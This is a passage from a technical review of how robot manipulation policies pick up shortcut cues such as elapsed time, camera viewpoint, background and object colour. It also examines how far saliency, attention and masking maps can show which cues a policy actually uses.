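### Varying the pace of demonstrations

Randomising the timing of training data can help if the policy also receives that timing. In *Chronos Policy*, Wang, Clark and Song (2026) varied sensor rates and delays during training and stamped each observation with its time relative to the present. They tested policies under altered timing on a simulated pivoting task that uses cameras and force sensors. An ordinary diffusion policy averaged 48.4% success. Randomising the training timing lowered this to 21.6% without time stamps, but raised it to 55.3% with them.

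Their policy uses a short history, so its time stamps can show how fast something is moving but not how long the episode has lasted. If the memory reached back to the start of the episode, relative time stamps would still reveal the elapsed time, because it would equal the age of the oldest frame.

Time-scaling augmentation instead changes the apparent speed of a demonstration. *RESTA* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on windows of frames and target actions spaced one, two or three steps apart, and gives it the spacing as an input. Across 16 simulated two-armed tasks, this raised average success from 67.5% to 74.6% with 25 demonstrations per task, and from 77.3% to 83.2% with 50. Adding reversed demonstrations of opposite tasks, such as closing a laptop to teach opening it, raised these averages to 78.4% and 85.2%.

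These gains are in data efficiency, and the method changes the pace only within short windows, so they provide little evidence about the elapsed-time shortcut. Zhang and An stretched and compressed whole remembered histories by factors between 0.5 and 2, along with adding pauses and replayed movements. The resulting policy was unaffected by pauses and clock speed, but it completed only 25 and 17 episodes without any interruption.

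### Beyond two counting tasks

Counting tasks are especially prone to this shortcut because the scene before the second pick looks much like the scene before the third, and camera images give little indication of how many picks the robot has made. Elapsed time is less useful to a policy when the scene shows what remains to be done. A policy without memory has no direct access to elapsed time, though it may use the robot's pose as a substitute.

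Zhang and An tried 15-second pauses on 12 other RoboMME tasks. A third counting task showed the same failure, with 9 successes when the pauses were in memory and 21 when they were hidden. Pauses also cut success from 33 to 7 on RouteStick, where the robot first watches a video of the route to follow, but there the pause frames pushed the video out of memory, and changing the clock speed had no effect. Several other tasks showed small losses or had success rates too low to interpret.

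A second simulated benchmark gives weaker evidence. A light blinks up to five times, and the robot must press a button once for each blink. Sequences with more blinks normally last longer. When Zhang and An made every sequence the same length, successes fell from 24 to 6 out of 50. Five of those six were on five-blink sequences, which normally last about as long as the fixed length. The policy performed poorly even before this change, so they treat the result as exploratory.

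All the pause experiments used scripted interruptions in simulation, and the detailed causal tests cover one family of policies. Because the real datasets have a regular pace, a policy trained on them could learn the same shortcut, but Zhang and An did not train one to test this. They also did not measure how often deployed robots pause without warning.

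## How backgrounds, viewpoints and object colours become tied to actions

An engineer can try leaving out pose readings, past commands and time stamps because they are separate inputs. The background, camera angle and object colour are much harder to remove because they are part of the same image as the object the robot has to grasp. Whether a policy comes to rely on them therefore depends heavily on how they vary in the training data.

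Xing and colleagues trace many visual shortcuts to pooling data from separate laboratories. Within one laboratory's recordings, the room may have no predictive value because it never changes, but in the pooled data it correlates with the robot's task.

### What pooled datasets look like

In Open X-Embodiment, only 165 of 182,158 task instructions appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets cover fewer than ten tasks. To measure visual variety, Xing and colleagues ran the first image of each episode through pretrained vision networks and calculated the similarity of the resulting features. Every sub-dataset was far less varied than ordinary photo collections such as ImageNet, and even DROID, a recent dataset built for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The size of that gap means little because the score depends exponentially on the distance between images, but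 they report the same general trend with other settings of the measure.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Carnegie Mellon, the robot does different tasks in entirely separate scenes. In one from Berkeley, people moved about behind the robot during recording, so changes in the background coincide with changes of task. A third, Language Table, splits into visual clusters because the lighting occasionally changed, but these clusters create no shortcut because the lighting was unrelated to the task.

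Three policies trained on the pooled data behaved as this account predicts. In SIMPLER, the researchers told them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in RT-1.

### How much the viewpoint reveals

Xing and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model in which the training data consists of two sub-datasets of equal size. Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, $u$ and $v$ are independent, and the two sub-datasets share no positions or viewpoints.

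The entropy $H$ of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. Finding the position in the pooled data takes one bit to settle which set the episode belongs to, plus the average uncertainty within a set:

$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1) + H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1) + H(v_2)}{2}$$

The viewpoint settles which set it is and says nothing more about the position, so the mutual information $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit. The researchers normalise this by the average of the two entropies. Writing $C$ for the sum of the four within-set entropies gives

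$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)} = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the normalised information is 1. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy within a sub-dataset is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the normalised information is 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within the sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation.

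The unnormalised information, however, is still 1 bit. The viewpoint identifies the sub-dataset as reliably as before, and the ratio falls only because more uncertainty about the position remains. With four positions per set, a policy that relied only on the viewpoint would pick the right position a quarter of the time, so training would push it to look for the object as well. But it could still learn to choose only among the four positions paired with the current viewpoint, and would then fail when the pairing changed.

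The weakness of the measure is clearer when only the viewpoint varies. With one position and four viewpoints per set, $C$ is 4 and the normalised information falls to 1/2, yet every viewpoint still determines the position exactly. The formula therefore can't show that adding viewpoints removes a shortcut. Any benefit must come from how networks learn, for instance because several viewpoints are harder to memorise than one.

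Sharing positions or viewpoints between the sets is different, because it can reduce the mutual information itself. Xing and colleagues give a bound for this case:

$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4 - S}{C + 4 - S}$$

Here $S$ (the paper's $C_{\text{interleave}}$) measures the overlap, from 0 when the sets share no values to 4 when they share all of them. The bound doesn't hold in general, because the proof treats position and viewpoint as independent wherever the sets share values. Suppose both sets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses the left position and the left camera 90% of the time each, and the second uses each only 10% of the time. Then $S$ is 4 and the bound is zero, but in the pooled data the camera's side matches the object's side in 82% of episodes, and the true normalised information is 0.32. Shared viewpoints remove the correlation only if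 both sets use them about equally often.

The distance between sub-datasets may also matter. Xing and colleagues show for a linear model that the cue with the larger spread gets the larger initial gradient, much as pose readings outweigh small changes in an image. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets are further apart in their images than in their instructions, which would favour visual cues.

### Changing the viewpoints in simulation

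To test the account, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets from ten LIBERO tasks. In each task, the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction names where the bowl starts. They removed a second bowl from the original scene, so a policy could do every task correctly just by finding the bowl in the image. One sub-dataset paired some starting places with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different places with a different range. At test time, they swapped the ranges.

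Researchers trained Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained π0, using 200 demonstrations per task. All three policies could end up choosing actions entirely by viewpoint and never succeeding. Widening the range of camera angles within each set of demonstrations, or moving the two sets' ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. More starting positions per set also helped the two vision-language-action models, MiniVLA and π0, but not Diffusion Policy, which received no language instruction.

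The researchers chose the angles to capture the point at which each policy's behaviour changed, so these results show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a real dataset needs. Widening a range also brings some training views closer to the test view, so a policy may succeed partly because the test image looks more familiar.

In one experiment, researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, giving each task its own, and MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero. The mutual information between viewpoint and task predicts this decline. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the viewpoint provides 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, whereas a separate viewpoint for each task provides all 3.3.

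### The same data, different policies

Factors other than the dataset also matter. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint test on two LIBERO tasks with more VLAs. They also built a test in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, in which the robot had to put a cube on a mat to the left or right. In training, the background was brown whenever the cube went left and white whenever it went right. The table gives results for the swapped pairings, in percent, averaged over three training runs. An attempt counts as a shortcut if the robot tried the task that went with the visual cue in training.

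| Policy | Viewpoint: success | Viewpoint: shortcut | Background: success | Background: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 4 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4 | 45 | 0 | 100 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the starting weights of the network that produces the actions. In the background test, the policy never followed the background when that network had already been trained on robot data, and always followed it otherwise. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining teaches a policy to use the instruction. However, pretraining on robot data didn't prevent the shortcut in π0 or π0.5.

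Fine-tuning π0.5 on two tasks with matching cues was enough to make it follow the viewpoint every time. This complicates one of Xing and colleagues' arguments. They point out that π0.5's developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used carefully controlled data instead, and they see the model's good generalisation as support for their account.

SmolVLA followed neither cue but still failed in at least 90% of the swapped trials. Its training data included both tasks and both backgrounds, but never in these combinations. In the background test, it succeeded 98% of the time with the original pairings. A low shortcut rate is therefore not evidence that a policy can do the task.

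### Linking the two sets

In Xing and colleagues' test on a real arm, the two targets were a tissue bag and a snack bag, both always on the table, with 20 demonstrations each. Adding paper as a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised π0's success from 0.2 to 0.75 when the pairings of target and camera were swapped.

The shortcut score fell to zero even though the new demonstrations did not break the original correlation. Every recording of the tissue bag task still came from the left camera, so a policy could have fitted all the data by fetching the paper when the instruction mentioned paper and otherwise fetching whichever bag went with the camera. Apparently, once π0 had to use the instruction to recognise one task, it used the instruction for the others as well. This is encouraging for anyone who can't film every object from every angle. However, the test had no control with the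 same number of extra demonstrations from a single camera, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

To break the correlation directly, the researchers used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single image, to produce each frame as the other camera might have seen it. Success rose to 0.55 and the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15. The smaller improvement than the other remedy's, which raised success to 0.75, could reflect flaws in the generated images. But with 10 trials per pairing, the two rates may represent only 11 and 15 successes, which are too close to rank the remedies.

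In another experiment, the researchers recorded a banana task with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon task with the right camera and no cloth. Only the relevant fruit was on the table in each recording. During testing, both fruits were present, and the instruction named the one that had been recorded in the other scene. The policy trained on the original recordings had a shortcut score of 0.8.

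The researchers then edited the training images. They cut out the fruit, filled in the background, pasted the other fruit in its place and put the original elsewhere as a distractor. On the real arm, the score fell to about a quarter. It also fell from the maximum of 1.0 in a similar test in SIMPLER. Part of this improvement may have come simply from showing two fruits at once, as the test did but the original recordings never did. In SIMPLER, the researchers analysed only shortcut behaviour, not task success, because their editing there was crude.

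### Object colour

Gerigk and colleagues also tied an object's colour to the action on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to put a cup on a target to its left or right, as instructed. The cup was purple in all 100 demonstrations of the left-hand task and green in all 100 of the right-hand task. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup went left. The researchers tested each combination of colour and instruction 20 times.

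| Cue that matched the side | Policy | Success, original pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | With older vision-language model | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | With older vision-language model | 100% | 0% | 100% |

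Colour predicted the side perfectly, but neither policy relied on it much. When the towel also predicted the side, one policy ignored the instruction in every swapped trial. The towel is a larger cue than the cup, which may explain the difference. However, the researchers did not test the towel without the colour correlation, so the effect may have depended on both cues. They also trained only one policy per condition, and in their simulated tests, results varied a lot between training runs of the same policy.

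A partial correlation between background and action can also cause failures. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real task in which a robot should pull a book from a shelf horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same experiment, reports that a diffusion policy succeeded in 44% of tests against white, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. Success rose to 84% after the researchers estimated which demonstrations contributed to failures, mainly horizontal pulls against white, and rebalanced the data. All the tests used the white background, so they don't show whether the new policy ignores the background or has just lost its bias towards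 one movement.

Colour can become a shortcut even when it doesn't vary in training, if it is enough to pick out the target. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT on simulated scenes containing a single object and a single container, and it succeeded almost every time. When they added three other objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right one only 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick, it still lifted the object in 93.8% of cases and then placed it in 95.5%, so its motor skills were intact. Shape mattered more for containers. When they added two containers of the same shape, the policy placed the object correctly in 33.9% of cases. They warn that they did not balance their objects' colours and shapes, so the pattern could differ with other objects.

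If colour neither varies nor distinguishes objects during training, a failure with new colours could just mean that the object looks unfamiliar. Results differ widely. In *ReShoot* (2026), a policy that had seen only black objects failed in all 40 trials with other colours. In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025), a grasping policy trained only on red toys did nearly as well on real objects as one trained on four colours (76% versus 80% success in the largest setting). The red toys came in many random shapes, which may have encouraged the policy to rely on shape.

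Narrow fine-tuning can also tie a task to one colour word. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting a green mug on a plate, then asked for the red or the blue mug. An existing method for training on few demonstrations failed all 20 attempts. Their own method succeeded in 19, but in only 9 without its penalty on changes to the pretrained image network. The pretrained model could evidently tell the mugs apart, and fine-tuning had damaged that ability.

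### When the scene determines the instruction

A VLA can ignore its instruction at little cost if the image already shows which task to do. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound:

$$I(\text{action};\, \text{instruction} \mid \text{image}) \;\le\; H(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image})$$

Once the image is known, the information that the instruction adds about the action can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If every demonstration with a cabinet in view has the instruction "open the cabinet", that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds nothing and a policy that ignores it can reach the same training loss as one that uses it. If 5% of those demonstrations have the instruction "close the cabinet" instead, the uncertainty is still only 0.29 bits. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, it is 3.3 bits, and a policy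 that ignores the instruction can only guess which task to do.

In LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task, while all the tasks in the Goal suite share a scene. Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and one without. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) withheld instructions when testing policies that had been trained with them. The table gives success rates in percent.

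| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Trained and tested without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction withheld in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction withheld in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction withheld in testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

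The second row shows that a policy can complete most LIBERO tasks without instructions, but not whether policies trained with instructions ignore them, which the last three rows test. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, hardly needed its instruction outside the Goal suite. π0 did need its instruction, although some of its drop in performance may have occurred because its training didn't include empty instructions.

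Instructions help more in predicting actions when the training data are varied and come from the real world. When Lian and colleagues trained on the Bridge and RT-1 datasets, the policy reached a training loss of 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without them. They call these losses comparable, but the loss without instructions is about 60% higher.

Another suggested reason that policies neglect the instruction is an imbalance in the training data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. A 30-second recording at ten frames per second has 300 images but one sentence. This imbalance alone doesn't make the instruction redundant, because one sentence can still determine which of two tasks is meant, but it gives the network far fewer distinct examples from which to learn what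 sentences mean.

### Giving a new instruction in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues also ran a cue-conflict test, in which they gave policies new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. They recorded how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene.

| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
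| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies may have done poorly on new tasks partly because they had not practised them, but that would not explain why the robots so often carried out the old task instead. In one group of scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. The policies therefore had some of the necessary skill but usually went to the familiar object. An emptier scene is also easier, so removing the shortcut may not account for the whole gain.

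*ManipScope* (2026) reports a similar test with red, blue and green objects, using 40 pairs of trials that differed only in the colour requested. A policy called Motus touched the same colour first in both trials of 38 pairs, while π0.5 did so in 9. Motus touched red in 48 of the 80 trials, and this preference mostly persisted when the red and blue objects swapped places, but *ManipScope* does not attribute it to colour or position alone.

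### When the instruction brings back an old location

Conversely, a policy can follow the instruction without using the image properly. If the butter was always in the same place during training, the word "butter" is enough to predict where the gripper should go.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two shortcuts with two changes to LIBERO scenes. First, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the six VLAs almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This test alone can't show which shortcut caused the behaviour, because both the scene and the instruction predicted that location in training.

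Next they kept the scene and requested a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model, TurboVLA, still went to the location for the scene's original task, so their movements followed the scene. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 responded to the instruction, but they went to a memorised location, the place where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. These models would pass a test of language understanding that checks only whether a new instruction changes the robot's movement.

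The same model can thus follow different cues after different training, so its resistance to one shortcut is weak evidence that it will resist another. SmolVLA ignored the viewpoint and the background in the tests by Gerigk and colleagues but followed the scene here, while π0 did the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how the instruction misleads π0.5. The part of the network that produces actions can use the instruction directly, or indirectly through image features that the instruction has already influenced. Under a stricter count that excluded locations used in other training tasks, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the indirect route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was already using the image to find the object, but the direct route often sent the arm to the old location. In the original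 scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place there, so success cannot show which one the policy is using.

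## What saliency and attention maps can show

Success in a familiar scene doesn't show which cue a policy uses, so researchers often turn to a saliency map, a picture that scores each image region by its supposed importance to the policy's output. A map that is bright over the cup and dark over the bowl could mean that the policy has learned the right cue, but that depends on what the brightness measures, which differs between the two common kinds of map.

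### Gradient maps

A gradient map measures how much one of the policy's outputs would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Training already uses backpropagation to compute how the error changes with each parameter of the network, and the same procedure can compute how an output changes with each pixel. A common score for pixel $p$ is

$$S_p = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_{p,c}}\right|$$

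where $a_k$ is the chosen output and $x_{p,c}$ is the pixel's brightness in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue). Suppose $a_k$ is a joint velocity and a pixel scores 0.002 radians per second per brightness level. Making that pixel five levels brighter would then change the velocity by about 0.01 radians per second. The estimate holds only for small changes, whereas moving a bowl replaces hundreds of pixels completely.

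A gradient map is computed for one policy output, which someone has to choose first. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train policies for a real arm that predict 50 future actions of eight numbers each, so a single camera image has 400 possible gradient maps. The map for the gripper's opening may look very different from the map for a shoulder joint. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the map also depends on the noise sample and on how many denoising steps the gradient passes through.

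A region can matter and still have a gradient near zero. If the policy is already commanding a fully closed gripper, making the cup slightly brighter does not change the command, although removing the cup might. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional feature map instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

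### Attention maps

Many recent policies are transformers, in which each action token gathers information from image patches through a weighted average:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

An attention layer compares the action token's query $q$ with each patch's key $k_j$ to compute a weight $\alpha_j$, then uses these weights to average the patches' values $v_j$. An attention map displays the weights, which measure how much each patch counts in the average, not how much the patch affects the action. Suppose the cup's patch has a weight of 0.7 and a value of magnitude 0.1, while the bowl's patch has a weight of 0.1 and a value of magnitude 2. The cup contributes 0.07 and the bowl 0.2, but the map is seven times as bright over the cup. Patches also exchange information in earlier layers, so the value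 at the cup's patch may partly describe the bowl.

Attention maps require even more choices than gradient maps. Yang and colleagues report their choices in unusual detail. They take the last of ten denoising steps, average over all attention heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer), and use only the first two of the 50 actions and the last four of the 18 layers that produce actions. The resulting map is a grid of 16 by 16 patches. These choices are reasonable, but the other 14 layers might give a different map.

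Some ways of choosing which attention map to show favour a focused one. *LatBot* (2025) displays the most concentrated map, the one with the lowest spatial entropy among all layers and heads. A network with hundreds of heads will probably have at least one that concentrates on something, even if the rest are diffuse.

### Two regions that always agree

Even a perfectly computed map can't show which of two correlated cues a policy would follow. In the kitchen demonstrations, a policy can estimate the cup's position from either the cup or the bowl. In a simplified example, each object's position is a single input, and the map scores each object by how far the gripper's aim shifts for every centimetre the object moves.

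Three hypothetical policies average the two estimates when these are within 1 cm of each other, as they always are in training. The policies differ only in what they do when the estimates are further apart.

| When the estimates disagree | Map on training images (cup, bowl) | Shift in aim if the bowl slides 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps averaging | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 cm |
| Follows the cup | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 cm |
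| Follows the bowl | 0.5, 0.5 | 10 cm |

All three policies have the same training error and the same map on every training image. The map gives the objects equal weight, but only the first policy weights them equally when they separate.

Credit can also swap between the regions. A fourth policy might aim at the estimated position of the cup or the bowl, whichever is further right. In training, the two estimates differ only by millimetre perception errors, so the map gives all the credit to the cup in one frame and all of it to the bowl in the next. The policy follows the bowl if someone slides it to the right, but follows the cup if they slide the bowl to the left.

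Linear models are an exception. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the gradient map of a linear model is the model's weights. For a policy that always takes the same weighted average, the map would therefore predict the shift exactly. Neural networks are not linear, so their maps may not predict it exactly.

### Testing the maps themselves

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

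Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps barely changed after the weights were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, so a person judging by eye could easily have taken the map for an explanation, even though the signs of its scores no longer matched the original.

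*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images, so it is less settled which methods pass. Its modified test used images with more than one object and separate networks trained to classify different objects. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed. This is good evidence that maps can locate a relevant object when the training task singles it out, but the kitchen demonstrations do not single out the relevant object.

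In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts more directly. They added a cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, to the training images for one class, and confirmed that the classifier used it by showing that adding the cue to other images changed the prediction. They then compared this classifier's maps with those of a classifier shown to ignore the cue. Gradient-based maps could reveal a visible tag or stripe pattern to someone who already suspected it and tested images containing it. They were much less useful for a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a cue that the classifier did not use.

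In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people detect a cue they had not been told about, and the gradient-based map did not help even those who had been told. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues.

The blurred background is a worrying case for robotics because several robot shortcuts are also not confined to one region of the image. A change of camera viewpoint alters the whole image, so a map cannot highlight it in one place. Elapsed time and joint readings may not appear in the image at all. If a map highlights a cup, the policy could be using its colour, shape or usual location.

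### Changing the game to test the claim

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims that bright regions showed what the agent was focusing on. Of these, 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

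Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the state of Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation of agents' play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this. But when the researchers moved the brick pattern sideways, the brightness weakened if the tunnel moved left and strengthened if it moved right, rather than simply moving with the tunnel. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but it doesn't prove that the agent wasn't aiming, because they measured the map and not where the ball went.

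In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the agent's saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the brightness over the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The map highlighted a feature that affected play, but brightness was a poor indicator of the size of the effect.

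The third claim was that nearby enemies are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. Enemies near the player looked brighter to someone watching the game, but over 1,000 frames the relationship between distance and brightness was very weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

### How robot papers use maps in 2026

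Maps remain common in robotics, where they often illustrate claims that the experiments don't test. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a VLA using a model that has learned to distinguish successful from failed attempts. They infer "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" because their attention maps highlight grippers and objects but not wall tiles or clutter. However, the maps colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention, so they can omit attention spread thinly across the background. Suppose 16 of 256 patches cover the object and receive 2.5% of the attention each, while the other 240 receive 0.25% each. The background then gets 60% of the attention, but a map of the top 10% colours only four patches, all on the object.

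Liu and colleagues also tested the policy with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds, which is better evidence of robustness. The policy succeeded in 86.1% of these trials and 85.7% of the ordinary ones. But the base policy, without their additional training, was just as stable, with success rates of 80.2% and 80.1%. The new method raised success overall, but the comparison provides no evidence that it made the policy less sensitive to distractors.

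*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of condensing an image network's final features. Spatial softmax, which outputs the average location of each feature, achieved 90.0% success on three simulated tasks, compared with 81.1% for average pooling, which outputs each feature's average strength. Its saliency maps were also more concentrated on objects, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that spatial softmax helps the network focus on what matters for the task.

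The success rates support the design, but the pooling method alone might explain the difference between the maps. Average pooling passes the same gradient to every location, while spatial softmax passes most of it to locations where the feature is already strong. If the maps are gradient-based, which Chen and colleagues don't specify, they could differ even before training. Maps from untrained networks would test this, and moving or replacing the highlighted objects would test whether the policy uses them.

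Yang and colleagues are more cautious, calling their attention maps qualitative evidence. They train a camera-only policy to imitate one that also has touch sensors. When the robot sorts smooth and rough balls, the map highlights the ball's surface, which they link to telling the textures apart. The camera-only policy succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and the ordinary π0.5 in 15, so any difference in attention had little visible effect on the outcome. Their robustness tests dimmed the whole image or moved the cameras, but did not alter the highlighted regions separately.

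Sometimes other evidence makes a saliency map's interpretation plausible. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, report gradient-based maps that highlight enemy robots and obstacles, "consistent with human intuition". But a separate detector has already drawn bright spots over the robots in the policy's input, and the mapping method includes the product of input and gradient, which is zero wherever the input is zero. The enemy might therefore stand out whatever the policy had learned. There is better evidence that the spots matter: in unfamiliar simulated scenes, policies trained without them scored 14.3 hits per episode, compared with 38.9 for policies trained with them.

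Measuring many maps is better than displaying a few. *VLA-Trace* (2026) measures how much the most attended patches overlap with the robot and the objects in LIBERO. In a task that requires turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it, attention moves from the stove to the pot at the right stage. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped objects in LIBERO scenes, π0.5 usually went to the requested object's old location. In an unchanged scene, the object is at its memorised location, so attention there doesn't show which of the two cues the policy is using.

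### What would make a map evidence

The best argument for maps is that they take little effort to produce. A gradient map takes one extra backward pass through the network, and an attention map only requires saving numbers that the network computes anyway, whereas a closed-loop test of one scene change may need dozens of attempts on a robot. If a table holds ten objects, researchers can use a map to choose which one to move first. Few people would have thought to alter the Amidar score, for example, without seeing it highlighted on a map. Atrey and colleagues recommend maps for exploring hypotheses, but not for confirming them. A dark region is a poor reason to skip a test, because the policy may rely on a cue that the map doesn't highlight.

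A map would have to predict what happens when a cue changes and the rest of the scene does not to count as evidence that a policy relies on that cue. To test this in the kitchen, someone could train several policies with the bowl always beside the cup and several more with the bowl placed at random. On the same images, the map should score the bowl higher for the policies that rely on it. The scores should also predict how far each gripper's aim shifts when the bowl slides 10 cm, and moving a low-scoring object should make little difference.

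A researcher who uses a saliency or attention map to test a prediction about a policy has to choose the layer, output and colour threshold before seeing the results, because one of the hundreds of possible maps is likely to match the prediction by chance. The prediction must also name a property of the object, such as a bowl's position or colour, because the same bright patch fits both. Masking the bowl or blocking attention to it is a quicker way to check the map's score for the bowl, but neither shows where the gripper would go if the bowl were somewhere else.

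## Masking parts of the image to measure their effect on actions

Masking tests how much a policy relies on part of an image by hiding that part, running the policy again and measuring how much the action changes. A gradient map instead estimates the effect of a smaller change, making a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers have long used masking to explain image classifiers. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Greydanus and colleagues, who in 2018 applied the idea to agents that play Atari games. Their method blurs one small spot at a time and scores it by the change in the agent's output.

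Blurring a single spot can miss a cue when another cue gives the policy the same information. If a policy can locate the cup from either the cup itself or the bowl, hiding one of them does not change its actions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead hide random combinations of regions, a technique they take from RISE, an explanation method for image classifiers. They call the resulting measure the Interventional Significance Score (ISS).

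### Scoring regions with random masks

For one moment in a recorded episode, the method works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the ordinary image and keep its action $a^*$.
2. Divide the image into a coarse 7 by 7 grid, choose at random which cells to hide, and replace the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the policy on the altered image and compute the squared distance between its new action and $a^*$.
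4. Add this distance to the score of every location that the mask hid, then repeat with a new mask.

After $N$ masks, the score of location $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a^*\rVert^2$$

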